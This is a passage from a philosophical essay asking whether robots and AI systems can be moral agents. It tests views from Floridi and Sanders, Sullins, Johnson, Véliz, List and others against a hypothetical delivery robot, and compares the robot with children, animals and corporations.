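Some philosophers go further and tie agency itself to life. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivists' three conditions for agency. An agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, actively regulate its interactions with them, and have standards for what goes well or badly for it that come from its own conditions of existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar arguably meets all three, but the courier's battery level seems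 to matter only to the delivery company. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and concluded that they are not agents. If the enactivists are right, the courier may not be an agent at all, moral or otherwise. But their conditions don't require an agent to be human. Mara would meet them, and so might a machine that had to keep itself in existence.

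Humans also learn morality by growing up. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and children do many of these unwillingly. A girl learns what an apology is by having to make one to the sister she has pushed over. Sliwa's point that first-hand experience matters for learning right from wrong gives this argument some support, but it doesn't prove that the human way of acquiring moral abilities is the only one. Most people learn their first language from their parents, but someone else can learn to speak the same language later from books and recordings. If a robot's training leaves out something that only childhood supplies, we should be able to say what the robot can't do as a result.

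The third part of the case is about mutual demands. Suppose a human courier breaks a promise to the patient. The patient can complain, and the courier can explain or apologise. If the patient then insults the courier, the courier can complain too. Moral agents make demands as well as meeting them, so a robot that logs complaints but never has any of its own would hardly be a member of the moral community.

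That is a serious objection to most imaginable robots, but someone can make moral choices without being admitted to the community. In Twain's novel the law treats Jim as property, and few of the townspeople would listen to a complaint from him. Near the end, he gives up his chance of escape to help a doctor treat the wounded Tom Sawyer. That is a moral choice, whatever the town thinks of him. Someone who makes moral choices has to be able to take part in making and answering moral demands. Jim could do this, and Mara did it for thirty years. Nobody has shown that a machine could do the same, but not being human wouldn't in itself prevent it.

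Gudmunsen even sees an advantage in moral agents that are unlike us. People correct one another's prejudices by comparing views, but consulting more humans can't correct a prejudice that all humans share. It would be "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Aliens would be ideal for this, but in their absence artificial agents with values of their own might do. A robot whose values were further from ours could teach us more, but it would be harder to tell whether they were moral values or just a fault in its training.

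### Young children

Belonging to the human species is not enough for moral agency either. If a two-year-old hurts his brother by throwing a toy brick at him, nobody seriously thinks he deserves the blame an adult would. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would say he does not yet have enough moral control, the ability to take in moral reasons and act on them. They exempt anyone with too little of it, including some people with a lasting deficiency such as psychopathy. The law makes a similar allowance. Fourie points out that a newborn is a legal person with rights, but children generally can't enter into contracts.

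Children acquire moral control gradually, with no sharp line at which they become moral agents. A four-year-old who brings her blanket to a crying friend seems to be responding to his distress, years before her parents would hold her to a promise. If robots ever became moral agents, there might be no sharp line for them either, and a robot might respond to some moral reasons before it was fit to be blamed for anything. Parents also scold and thank small children as if they were already responsible, partly because this helps them become responsible.

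Scolding probably could not work in the same way on a robot. The girl minds being scolded because she wants her mother's approval and hates to be left out. An engineer who gives version B a low score for a bad delivery will change what it does next time, but we don't know whether it minds. Parents also have excellent evidence that their children will become moral agents, since nearly all children do, and there is no such record for robots. Version B can already give fluent reasons for stopping, which no toddler could. We take that fluency as a sign of maturity in a child because it comes after years of living with other people, but a robot might become fluent without maturing in any other way.

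### Animals

Animals sometimes seem to act well without reasoning. *Good Dog?*, by the philosopher Mark Rowlands in The Philosophers' Magazine, collects examples. A dog in Chile weaved through motorway traffic to drag an unconscious dog to the roadside. When an elephant called Eleanor collapsed, Grace, an elephant from another family, repeatedly tried to lift her, stayed with her for an hour as night fell, and came back in the morning. In a 1959 experiment, Russell Church showed that rats would not press a lever for food if doing so gave other rats an electric shock. A few years later, Stanley Wechkin found that hungry rhesus monkeys refused food if taking it shocked another monkey, and one of them refused for twelve days.

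Most philosophers nevertheless deny that animals act morally. Rowlands reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. A dog cannot critically examine its own motives.
2. It therefore has no control over them.
3. It therefore isn't responsible for acting on them.
4. "Ought" implies "can", so a being that isn't responsible for what it does can't act morally.
5. Dogs therefore can't act morally.

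The first step draws heavily on Kant. Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, says that a frightened animal is aware of something as a thing to run from. A rational animal is also aware that she is afraid and inclined to run, so she can ask herself whether she should.

One of Rowlands's two objections is that examining a motive gives me control over it only if I control the examination. Psychologists have found that circumstances people don't notice can skew their answers when they ask themselves what to do. If I need a second examination to control the first, the same problem arises for the second, and control remains unexplained. This is a good objection to the idea that self-examination is enough for control. But the argument about dogs needs only the weaker idea that control requires self-examination, which the objection doesn't refute.

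The other objection is to the fourth step. A smoker who wants a long life ought to quit, in the sense that quitting would be prudent, even if he can't. Similarly, Rowlands says, the dog ought to help its friend in the sense that helping would be good, whether or not the dog controls what it does. This weakens the link between "ought" and "can", but it doesn't yet show that the dog acts morally. It would also be good if the traffic stopped, and that wouldn't mean the traffic was acting morally.

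What matters most, therefore, is what motivates the animal. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes motivate it. He thinks that in animals these considerations are emotions with moral content, such as concern for another's welfare. On this view, a dog can be a moral subject without being a moral agent. We could sincerely call its action kind without holding the dog responsible for it.

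It is hard to know whether the animals in these stories care about each other. A rat might leave the lever alone because it finds another rat's squeals unpleasant, which would make it more like Kant's shopkeeper than Huck. Researchers could test this by giving the rat a second lever that only shuts out the noise.

Rowlands also has critics who disagree about what acting for a reason is. Tom Sorell thinks that certain kinds of reason must actually produce a moral agent's behaviour, even if the agent can't describe its acts in moral terms, and that only humans meet this condition. In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that the beings Rowlands describes only respond to moral reasons and do not act for them. But Ring also thinks that some animals are responsible for what they do, and that Rowlands misses this because he confuses moral agency with an ideal of moral autonomy that only some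 humans can aim at. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* argues that if "acting for moral reasons" means what it means for people, it is hard to see why the animals aren't responsible, but if it means something weaker, they are less moral than Rowlands says.

If Rowlands is right, version B might stop for a moral reason and still not be a fit target of praise or blame. Some future robots might occupy this halfway position between a moral agent and a cash register, but they would have to qualify for different reasons than the dog. The dog might qualify because it seems to care about its friend, though it can't explain itself or consider an argument. Version B can explain itself, but we don't know whether it cares about anything. Someone who counts the dog as a moral subject because of its feelings therefore has no reason yet to count the robot as one.

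### Corporations

Unlike dogs, corporations can explain themselves, and courts already hold them responsible. A corporation is made up of humans but is not a human being, and it has no brain or body of its own. In 1979, the philosopher Peter French argued that corporations are nonetheless agents. As Fourie explains, French pointed to a corporation's internal decision structure, its organisational chart and decision-making rules. These turn what various employees want and do into the company's own decisions.

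Christian List and Philip Pettit strengthened this argument by showing that a group can take a position that its members don't hold. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes Pettit's example of three employees, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe, who must decide whether to give up some of their pay for a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable.

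| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the three vote on the proposal as a whole, it fails by three votes to none. If they vote on each question separately and act on the answers, each answer is yes by two votes to one, and the group makes a sacrifice that all its members oppose. If the group followed the majority on everything, it would hold that all the conditions for the sacrifice are met but that it should not make the sacrifice. To be consistent, it must depart from the majority view somewhere. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) cites mathematical results that generalise the example. Roughly, a group may be able to remain rational only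 if its view on a question depends on more than what its members think about that question.

List gives a second argument that some groups are literally agents. Economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as having goals and beliefs, just as physicists can't explain falling objects without gravity. This is a provisional reason to believe that firms really have them. The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, and neither are villagers who merely cooperate.

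Manuel Velasquez, the most persistent critic of this view, replies that actions always originate in a corporation's members. As Fourie summarises his account, people have conscious minds in which their intentions literally exist, while a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, as when the law treats it as though it had them. The voting example shows that we can't infer the group's position on the sacrifice from the members' opinions about it. But this doesn't refute Velasquez, because a spreadsheet could turn the nine answers into the same verdict, and nobody would think the spreadsheet had an opinion about safety.

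A real group agent need not be a moral agent. List suggests three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have access to the information it needs to make them, and have control over its choice. List thinks that dogs fail the first condition and that a well-organised company can meet all three. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments. If the patient writes to the pharmacy to object to how it treats late deliveries, the pharmacy can consider her reasons and defend or change its policy. Pettit calls an agent that we can engage with in this way "conversable".

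Pettit's conditions for moral agency are autonomy, normative judgment and self-control. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* objects that if corporations meet these conditions, a liberal democracy ought to give them the vote, which few people would accept. A similar argument would apply to robots, and a manufacturer could produce a million voters. But most seventeen-year-olds can be held morally responsible for theft, and they can't vote in national elections. The objection succeeds only if moral agency is all that matters in deciding who should vote.

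### From corporations to robots

List extends the argument to AI on the grounds that different materials can support the same kind of agency. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Brains can support these in animals, electronics in robots, and people following procedures in groups. List describes a group agent as an AI system that runs on people. If so, a company that answers for its actions is already a responsible artificial agent. List thought that electronic hardware was no barrier in principle, but didn't think that the AI systems of 2021 met the three conditions. Hakli and Mäkelä also compare groups with robots in a 2019 article, but argue that neither is morally responsible.

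For anyone who already blames companies as well as the people in them, the comparison shows that a moral agent need not be human. It gives much weaker support to the idea that robots can be moral agents, because a company may depend on its staff for its moral abilities. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an agent does, from enablers, who design, build or regulate it. A company has both, but a fully autonomous robot has only enablers. When the pharmacy reconsiders its policy, human beings read the patient's letter and feel that her complaint matters. If copies of version A replaced everyone on the ethics committee, the pharmacy could no longer do this.

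List replies that what matters is whether the whole agent is conversable, not how it becomes so, and that a robot would simply need a different mechanism. That may be true, but corporations can't be the evidence for it, because people are the only mechanism they have ever used. The human brain is a better example. No single neuron can weigh a reason or read a letter, but a person can, so a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. We can't learn from company law whether silicon parts could combine in the same way, because that is a question about minds.

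In one respect a robot is more independent than a company. As List observes, people make up a group, so what they do determines what the group does. A robot's designers only cause it to exist and influence what it does, much as parents do with a child, and it can go on acting without them, so it is harder to redescribe its behaviour as something that people are doing. But a robot has no members whose judgment it can use, so any moral judgment it exercises in its designers' absence has to be its own.

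Some agents will not fit neatly on either side of this comparison. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI systems could be blameworthy. Suppose that version B takes Chloe's place in the safety vote and gives the same answers. The table stays the same, and the group still makes a sacrifice that none of its members supports. But Ana and Ben disagree on two of the three questions, so the robot's answers decide those two, and the group's judgment no longer comes entirely from people.

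## Can something without a mind be a moral agent?

When the courier robot stops, the injured cyclist can see what it does, but not whether it believes, wants or intends anything. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that the robot could be a moral agent either way, because moral agency doesn't require mental states, free will or responsibility. They call this theory "mind-less morality". It depends on a new definition of "moral agent", which they build from a general account of how people describe things.

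### Levels of abstraction

Suppose three people are discussing a used car. The buyer asks how many owners it has had, the mechanic asks about the engine, and the insurer asks what the spare parts cost. They describe the same car by different features. Floridi and Sanders call such a set of features a level of abstraction. More exactly, a level is a set of observables, each of which stands for a feature and has a fixed range of possible values. The cyclist can observe the courier's position, its speed and the words from its loudspeaker. An engineer with access to the software can also observe every number in its memory.

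Floridi and Sanders think that we can't say whether something is an agent until we have chosen a level. They deny that this makes every answer as good as any other, because some levels suit a purpose better than others. At the chosen level, the thing has a state, which consists of the current values of its observables, and rules by which that state changes. It is an agent if it meets three criteria:

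- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other. The courier brakes for a pedestrian, and the pedestrian steps back from the courier.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside. The courier might revise its route while standing still.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. After skidding on wet leaves, the courier might start to brake earlier in autumn.

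Autonomy in this sense is easier to achieve than personal autonomy. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) repeats Floridi's example of a pendulum as something that has it. But a pendulum isn't an agent, because it lacks the other two properties, and a rock has none of the three.

The choice of level matters most for adaptability. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. She removes the beads she picked if Menace loses, and adds more of the same colours if it ties or wins. After enough games, Menace never loses.

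Someone who watches Menace play a single game can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At that level the rules don't change, so Menace is not an agent.

### From agents to moral agents

On this theory, an agent is a moral agent as long as it can act in a way that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital camera. Both respond to a patient's condition, make decisions and revise their methods based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but we can't tell which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if the human is a moral agent, the machine must be one too.

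This conclusion is too quick, because two things that look alike on a recording may still differ in ways it leaves out. The camera also can't show whether H misread a label or wanted the patient's money, which greatly affects what we think of H.

The adaptability criterion also gives odd results for the courier. Version A never changes its rule about people on the ground, so it probably isn't an agent. Version B is an agent if it keeps learning as it drives. But if the manufacturer stopped its learning before selling it, it may not be one, even if it treats the cyclist exactly the same way. A woman with a brain injury that prevents her from forming new memories may learn very little from experience, but she still makes a moral choice if she returns a stranger's wallet.

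*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to the theory by comparing the user's view of a machine with the designer's. If the machine acts according to a table it cannot modify, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. The article concludes that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

Floridi and Sanders could reply that people also stop looking like agents at a low enough level, since a scientist who records only the firing of neurons won't find a person in her data. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which level to use for moral judgments. If the courier is an agent at the cyclist's level but not at the engineer's, we need a reason to prefer the cyclist's level, and the fact that she knows less about the robot isn't a good one. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality (2012)* argues that no level is the natural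 one, and that the level Floridi and Sanders chose for moral agents is too artificial and too simple.

### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders also define morally good and evil agents. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on the highest number they will tolerate. For a hospital thermostat, the number could measure how far the patients' well-being is from what it should be. An agent is morally good if all its actions keep the number at or below that limit, and morally evil if any action pushes it higher.

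Suppose the courier's threshold limits how closely it can pass pedestrians. It stays within the limit in 99.99% of its actions, and one violation doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that it stays within the limit in all *n* actions is then 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of actions | Chance that the courier still counts as good |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

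After 10,000 actions, the courier has only about a 37% chance of still counting as good, although its behavior hasn't changed. A robot a hundred times less careful, which violates the threshold in 1% of its actions, has the same chance after only 100 actions. Under this definition, whether an agent counts as good therefore depends on how long it has worked as well as how it behaves. Any agent with a constant chance of failure, however small, will almost certainly become evil if it works for long enough.

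Real violations would often come in clusters. A courier with a faulty camera might have twenty near misses on one foggy morning and none for the rest of the year. At the same average rate of violations, clustering makes a perfect record more likely, but one violation is still enough to make the agent evil.

An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the whole record instead of to each action. Floridi suggests something similar for an email filter, which could count as good if it misfiles no more than a fixed percentage of messages. If we allowed the courier one violation in every thousand actions, it would almost certainly pass. But under a simple percentage, a scratched car door and a dead child would count the same. Somebody would have to decide how much worse the child's death is and build that into the function.

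Floridi and Sanders accept that human beings use their own ethical judgment to set the tolerance. The agent only has to stay within it and need not know it exists. They suggest that even Menace would behave unethically if a company sold it as an opponent in a computer game and it lost after its training was over, because customers would get bored and the game might fail. "Evil" here seems to mean little more than "below the required standard", a description that could also apply to an ordinary appliance such as a kettle.

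### The source of a harm

Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never meant that such a machine deserves blame. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, they argue that autonomous software has produced a hybrid of the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

Their theory of agents makes a related distinction between accountability and responsibility. An agent is morally accountable for an outcome if it is the source and the outcome is morally good or evil. To be morally responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing. In the Greek myth, Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are, so under this theory he is accountable for what happened but not responsible. The same is true of a rescue dog that finds a missing child, because it thinks it is playing a game.

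When Floridi and Sanders call a robot accountable, they are using the word in a special sense and don't mean that it could answer the patient's complaint. Himma, by contrast, treats "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the ideas of responsibility and accountability sometimes overlap.

They agree that it would be ridiculous to scold a machine. If a machine does harm, they recommend dealing with it directly, in steps that correspond to society's penalties for people. We could first monitor and modify it, then disconnect it from other systems, and finally delete it without keeping a backup. They compare this to building higher banks along a river that floods, which doesn't punish the river. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly.

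This is sensible advice for a courier that keeps hitting pedestrians. But a transport company would also repair a lorry whose brakes kept failing, take it off the road or scrap it, without needing to think of it as a moral agent.

### Sullins's three questions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this theory but asks more of a robot. His tests are still much easier to pass than the standard account of moral agency, because a robot doesn't need to be a person or have real beliefs. It is a moral agent if the answer to three questions is yes:

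1. Is it significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users, in the engineer's sense?
2. Is its behaviour so complex that we can explain it only by ascribing to it an intention or disposition to do good or harm?
3. Can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone else?

Sullins imagines a robot nurse that looks after its patients so well that we can explain its behavior only by ascribing to it the belief that it has a duty to care for them. This belief may be "merely apparent", as long as it guides the robot through moral problems. He also compares robots to guide dogs, which people have bred and trained for a purpose. We praise both the trainer and the dog when a guide dog does its job well. Sullins thinks a robot's programmers are likewise only partly responsible for what it does.

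Version A fails the second question because its one rule explains why it stops. Version B may pass all three. It drives on when the medicine is urgent, and the simplest explanation is that it believes it has a duty to the patient.

A robot could seem dutiful without being so, like the courier trained only to get good ratings, but a test on an empty road would reveal this. The more situations a robot's apparent belief holds up in, the harder it becomes to say why the belief isn't real. Someone who thinks a belief is just a state that guides behaviour in the right way would say it is real. On that view, a robot that passes the strictest version of the test has a mind of some kind, so it isn't an example of a mindless moral agent.

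Sullins did not think anyone had built the robot nurse yet. He recommends treating simpler robots in policing and war like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators. He also says that a robot that passes all three tests would have moral rights. That claim needs a further argument, because a robot's apparent belief about its duties to others doesn't show that anyone can wrong the robot.

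### Johnson on intending to act

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defends the traditional view that a moral agent must have a mind. She lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to be an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
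3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient.

Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four conditions. The courier moves because of what happens in its circuits, and its movement affects the cyclist, who can be helped or harmed. But she says computers have no mental states, and that even if we decided to call their internal states mental, computers would still lack an intending to act.

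Johnson uses an example to show what she thinks is missing. John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe that she is about to do something terrible and want to stop her. Both can see a gun, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed an "intending to act", which Johnson says came from his freedom.

Version B seems to have something similar. It weighs the cyclist's need against the patient's, settles on stopping, and sticks to that decision while it parks and calls for help. A state that ends deliberation and guides what happens next does much of what an intention does in a person. Johnson would say that calling it an intention is only a metaphor, because it doesn't come from freedom. But she admits that some learning machines may be non-deterministic, and says we have no way of knowing whether this is the same morally relevant kind of non-determinism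 that humans have. This supports the conclusion that we don't know whether computers can intend anything, but not her stronger conclusion that they can never be moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders answer this kind of objection by arguing that intentional states are desirable but unnecessary for moral agency. One of their reasons is that we can't observe another agent's mind directly, even a human's. But courts regularly distinguish murder from accident by examining what the accused wrote, bought and lied about. We should be careful in ascribing intentions because they are hard to observe, but that difficulty is no reason to define moral agency without them.

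Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral, either. Suppose a child steps on a landmine that soldiers buried years ago. Neither the soldiers nor the mine's designers intended to kill this child, and nobody was in control when it exploded. But people designed the mine to explode under pressure and put it where it was, which makes it different from a falling rock. For Johnson, the designer, the user and the artifact all contribute to what happens. She takes the same view of a program that learns better ways to break into computers, since it learns as people programmed it to learn. She considers such things "moral entities", but not moral agents by themselves.

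She therefore rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine from the people who make and use it. She thinks it is dangerous to call computers independent moral agents, because we may forget that people chose to build them that way. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) raises a similar worry about current AI models. If a company convinces the public that its model is an agent, it may be able to shift blame to the model. This risk is a good reason to be careful about what we call agents, but it doesn't settle whether a robot is one. A father who tries to escape blame by pointing out that his adult son is a moral agent is still right that his son is one.

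### Stahl on meaning

Stahl (2004) argues in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* that the computers of his time could not be moral agents because they didn't grasp the meaning of what they processed. He defines information as data with meaning and says computers process only data.

In Stahl's example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. We can't judge this until we know more. The person may have been saving her from a reckless skater, or she may have asked to be pushed, or the person may have wanted a lorry to hit her. The scene has endless other facts, most of them irrelevant, and Stahl says no algorithm can pick out the relevant ones in advance. People can do it because they live in the situation and understand what it means to those involved.

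Stahl applied this to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. An interrogator discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't identify it more often than chance. Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon. Chatbots can now discuss the old lady fluently and ask whether there was a skater, so machines have become much better at picking out relevant facts than he expected.

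But this doesn't show that the chatbots understand what they are discussing. Stahl pointed out that a machine could pass by being good at moral argument, and we would learn little about whether it acted morally. He didn't rule out that a machine could understand. But following Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, he thought a machine would have to take part in human life to learn what words mean. It would need a body, emotions and the ability to learn, and it would have to connect with people on equal terms. Version B has a body and can learn, but the story gives us no reason to think that it has emotions or that anyone treats it as an equal.

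### Has the subject changed?

Floridi and Sanders can give Johnson and Stahl the same answer, that a machine might need intentions or a grasp of meaning to be responsible for a death, but not to be the source of one. Their critics object that being the source of a death doesn't make a machine a moral agent. On Himma's account, moral agency includes responsibility. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that the theory reduces moral agency to a set of functions. They would say that a program that screens job applicants without understanding what justice is behaves but does not act, even if it does a great deal of good or harm.

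One of Floridi and Sanders's own examples supports this complaint. SmartPaint is a coating for buildings and other structures. When vibrations threaten to crack the structure, the paint's electrical properties change, and engineers can measure the change. Floridi and Sanders say SmartPaint is an agent at a suitable level of abstraction. Since its warning could save lives, it seems to follow that the paint is a moral agent. A landmine is not a moral agent, because it never adapts.

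If all that matters is being a source of good or evil, there is no obvious reason to count the paint as a moral agent but not the mine. If adaptability matters because an adaptable agent can do better once it has been given a reason to, then the more basic requirement is the ability to respond to reasons, and an agent can meet the three criteria without having that ability.

Floridi and Sanders reply that their critics wrongly treat all moral evaluation as evaluation of responsibility. Parents tell a small child that he has done something bad long before he can be held responsible for it. The theory also has a practical advantage. Large teams write software, often using parts that others made, and it may behave in ways that none of them could foresee. If we insist on finding a guilty human whenever it causes harm, we may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

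These are good reasons to look for sources of harm as well as culprits, but we can do that without calling the sources moral agents. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for any part of a network of people and things that has moral implications, and considers this a sound alternative to attributing moral agency to artifacts. The paint, the landmine and both versions of the courier are all moral factors. The child is different because his parents hope he will understand what they tell him and behave better as a result.

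### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since developed the theory into a general account of AI, which he set out in 2023 in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* and expanded in 2025. He sees AI systems as a new kind of agent rather than a new kind of intelligence, and argues that they disprove the old assumption that anything that acts intelligently must be intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, summarises his view that these systems can solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

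Some of the evidence Floridi gave in 2023 is out of date. He cited a chatbot that failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, a mistake that current systems don't make. He can still argue that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but in that case a wrong answer was never the main reason for denying that chatbots understand.

Other philosophers question whether agency and intelligence can be fully separated. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others assume that artificial systems can act, without asking how that is possible. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems (2025)* points out that the three original criteria don't mention goals, although people usually design AI systems to achieve them. Floridi and Sanders had answered that they could easily add goals to the list, since machines can have goal-directed behaviour too. *Agency in Humans and AI (2026)*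 argues that agency is central to how intelligence develops in both natural and artificial systems. If so, machines that become better agents may soon become intelligent too.

Even if Floridi is right, his account doesn't describe a moral agent in the demanding sense. An AI system with no understanding or intentions can't treat the cyclist's injury as a reason to stop, so its stopping isn't a moral choice, even if it does good. If he is wrong, and some machines do understand and intend things, then those machines have minds in at least one sense, so they aren't examples of moral agents without minds. A mind in that sense may require little more than the representations and goals that List expects of any agent, and version B might have those even if it has never felt anything.

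## Must a moral agent be conscious?

Even if version B of the courier has beliefs, goals and plans, it might feel nothing when it sees the injured cyclist. A being has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences that feel like something to it, such as the sting of a burn or the taste of coffee. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which a being has if it can use the information in one part of its mind for memory, reasoning and planning. A robot with a heat sensor might register that its arm is too hot, remember what it touched and avoid it next time, without feeling any sting. Semler considers access consciousness plainly necessary for moral agency. The dispute is about whether a moral agent also needs phenomenal consciousness, which most of the people involved simply call "consciousness".

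### Deliberation, praise and blame

Himma thinks that both capacities in his account, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, presuppose consciousness. Gudmunsen finds two arguments for this in Himma's 2009 article. The first is that the idea of deliberation involves being able to reason consciously. The second is that only conscious beings can be held accountable, because praise and censure make sense only for beings that can experience states like pride and shame, and nobody could reward or punish something that wasn't conscious.

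The claim about deliberation is hard to assess because it depends so much on what "deliberation" means. Version B compares two people's needs, estimates the delay and settles on stopping. Someone who agrees with Himma will say that it calculated but didn't deliberate. Even if that is the right way to use the word, we would still want to know what the robot can't do because it only calculates, and why that matters morally.

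The claim about accountability is stronger, since there seems to be little point in blaming something that can't mind being blamed. But we sometimes blame people who will never know about it. A historian who blames a dead king for a massacre isn't trying to make him ashamed. Himma could reply that the king was able to feel shame when he ordered the massacre, whereas the robot never could. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the ability to feel shame matters so much if the historian can judge the king without knowing whether he ever felt any.

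### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a philosophical zombie could be a moral agent. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. It could give to charity, defend the vulnerable, or insult and betray people, but it wouldn't be glad to have saved a life or feel guilty for having taken one. Véliz concludes that it wouldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms and robots aren't moral agents for the same reason.

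Strictly, Véliz requires sentience, by which she means at least the ability to feel pleasure and pain. A being that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient in this sense.

In Véliz's main example, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy groceries, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so Véliz thinks the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. People have what she calls an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine the results, and we may flinch at the thought of injuring someone because we remember what pain is like. Following Hume, Véliz thinks that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without feelings.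 She thinks a machine wouldn't value anything even if it had a list of "values", each with a number for its importance.

Moor ranked explicit ethical agents, which work out for themselves what is ethical, below full ethical agents, which are also conscious. Véliz thinks these are the same category, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience. If she is right, version B can't be what it appears to be.

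Some of her other examples have little to do with feeling. She says that a killer robot can't become a pacifist and that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. But a zombie would not have these limitations, since it would do whatever a person would do. Chatbots also now often change their answers when someone argues with them. The case for sentience therefore depends mainly on examples like the sore foot.

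That example isn't decisive either. People born unable to feel physical pain can still treat someone else's pain as a reason. Véliz can accept this, because she thinks knowing what some pains and pleasures are like is enough. She and her opponents disagree about a being that has never had a bad experience of any kind.

### Wrongness and the colour red

Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler sets out and criticises, is a neo-sentimentalist. Roughly, he thinks that judging an act wrong involves judging that emotions such as guilt or anger would be a fitting response to it. He argues that we can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if we have mastered when such emotions are called for.

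Rodogno compares the concept of wrongness with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light reflected by anything she touches could sort tomatoes from lemons and draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp why some colours seem cheerful or calming, because that depends on what the colours look like. In the same way, he thinks, a being without moral emotions would miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

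### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines that engineers have asked a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give the robot any ability they like, but they can't make it conscious. Semler goes through the abilities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have each of them without being conscious.

A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these don't have to feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this when she takes her passport to Zurich, but the belief has no feeling attached to it. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing. Some philosophers link desire to pleasure, but if pleasure is what we feel when we get what we want, it is an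 effect of the desire and not the desire itself. An intention to raise one's arm is largely a plan.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, so a critic could say that their unfelt beliefs and desires count as mental states only because they belong to minds that also feel. Semler would ask why a mind has to feel for its unfelt states to count. The most popular theories explain belief by what it represents, by patterns of behaviour or by its causes and effects, and none of these requires experience. She also warns that if only conscious actions counted, people might not be moral agents in much of what they do without thinking. A driver often brakes without noticing, and we still hold him responsible for how he drives.

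A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler thinks we can have many concepts without the experiences that go with them. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. Pain is a harder case because the feeling seems central to it. But we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when other people are hurt. A being with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects their behavior, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

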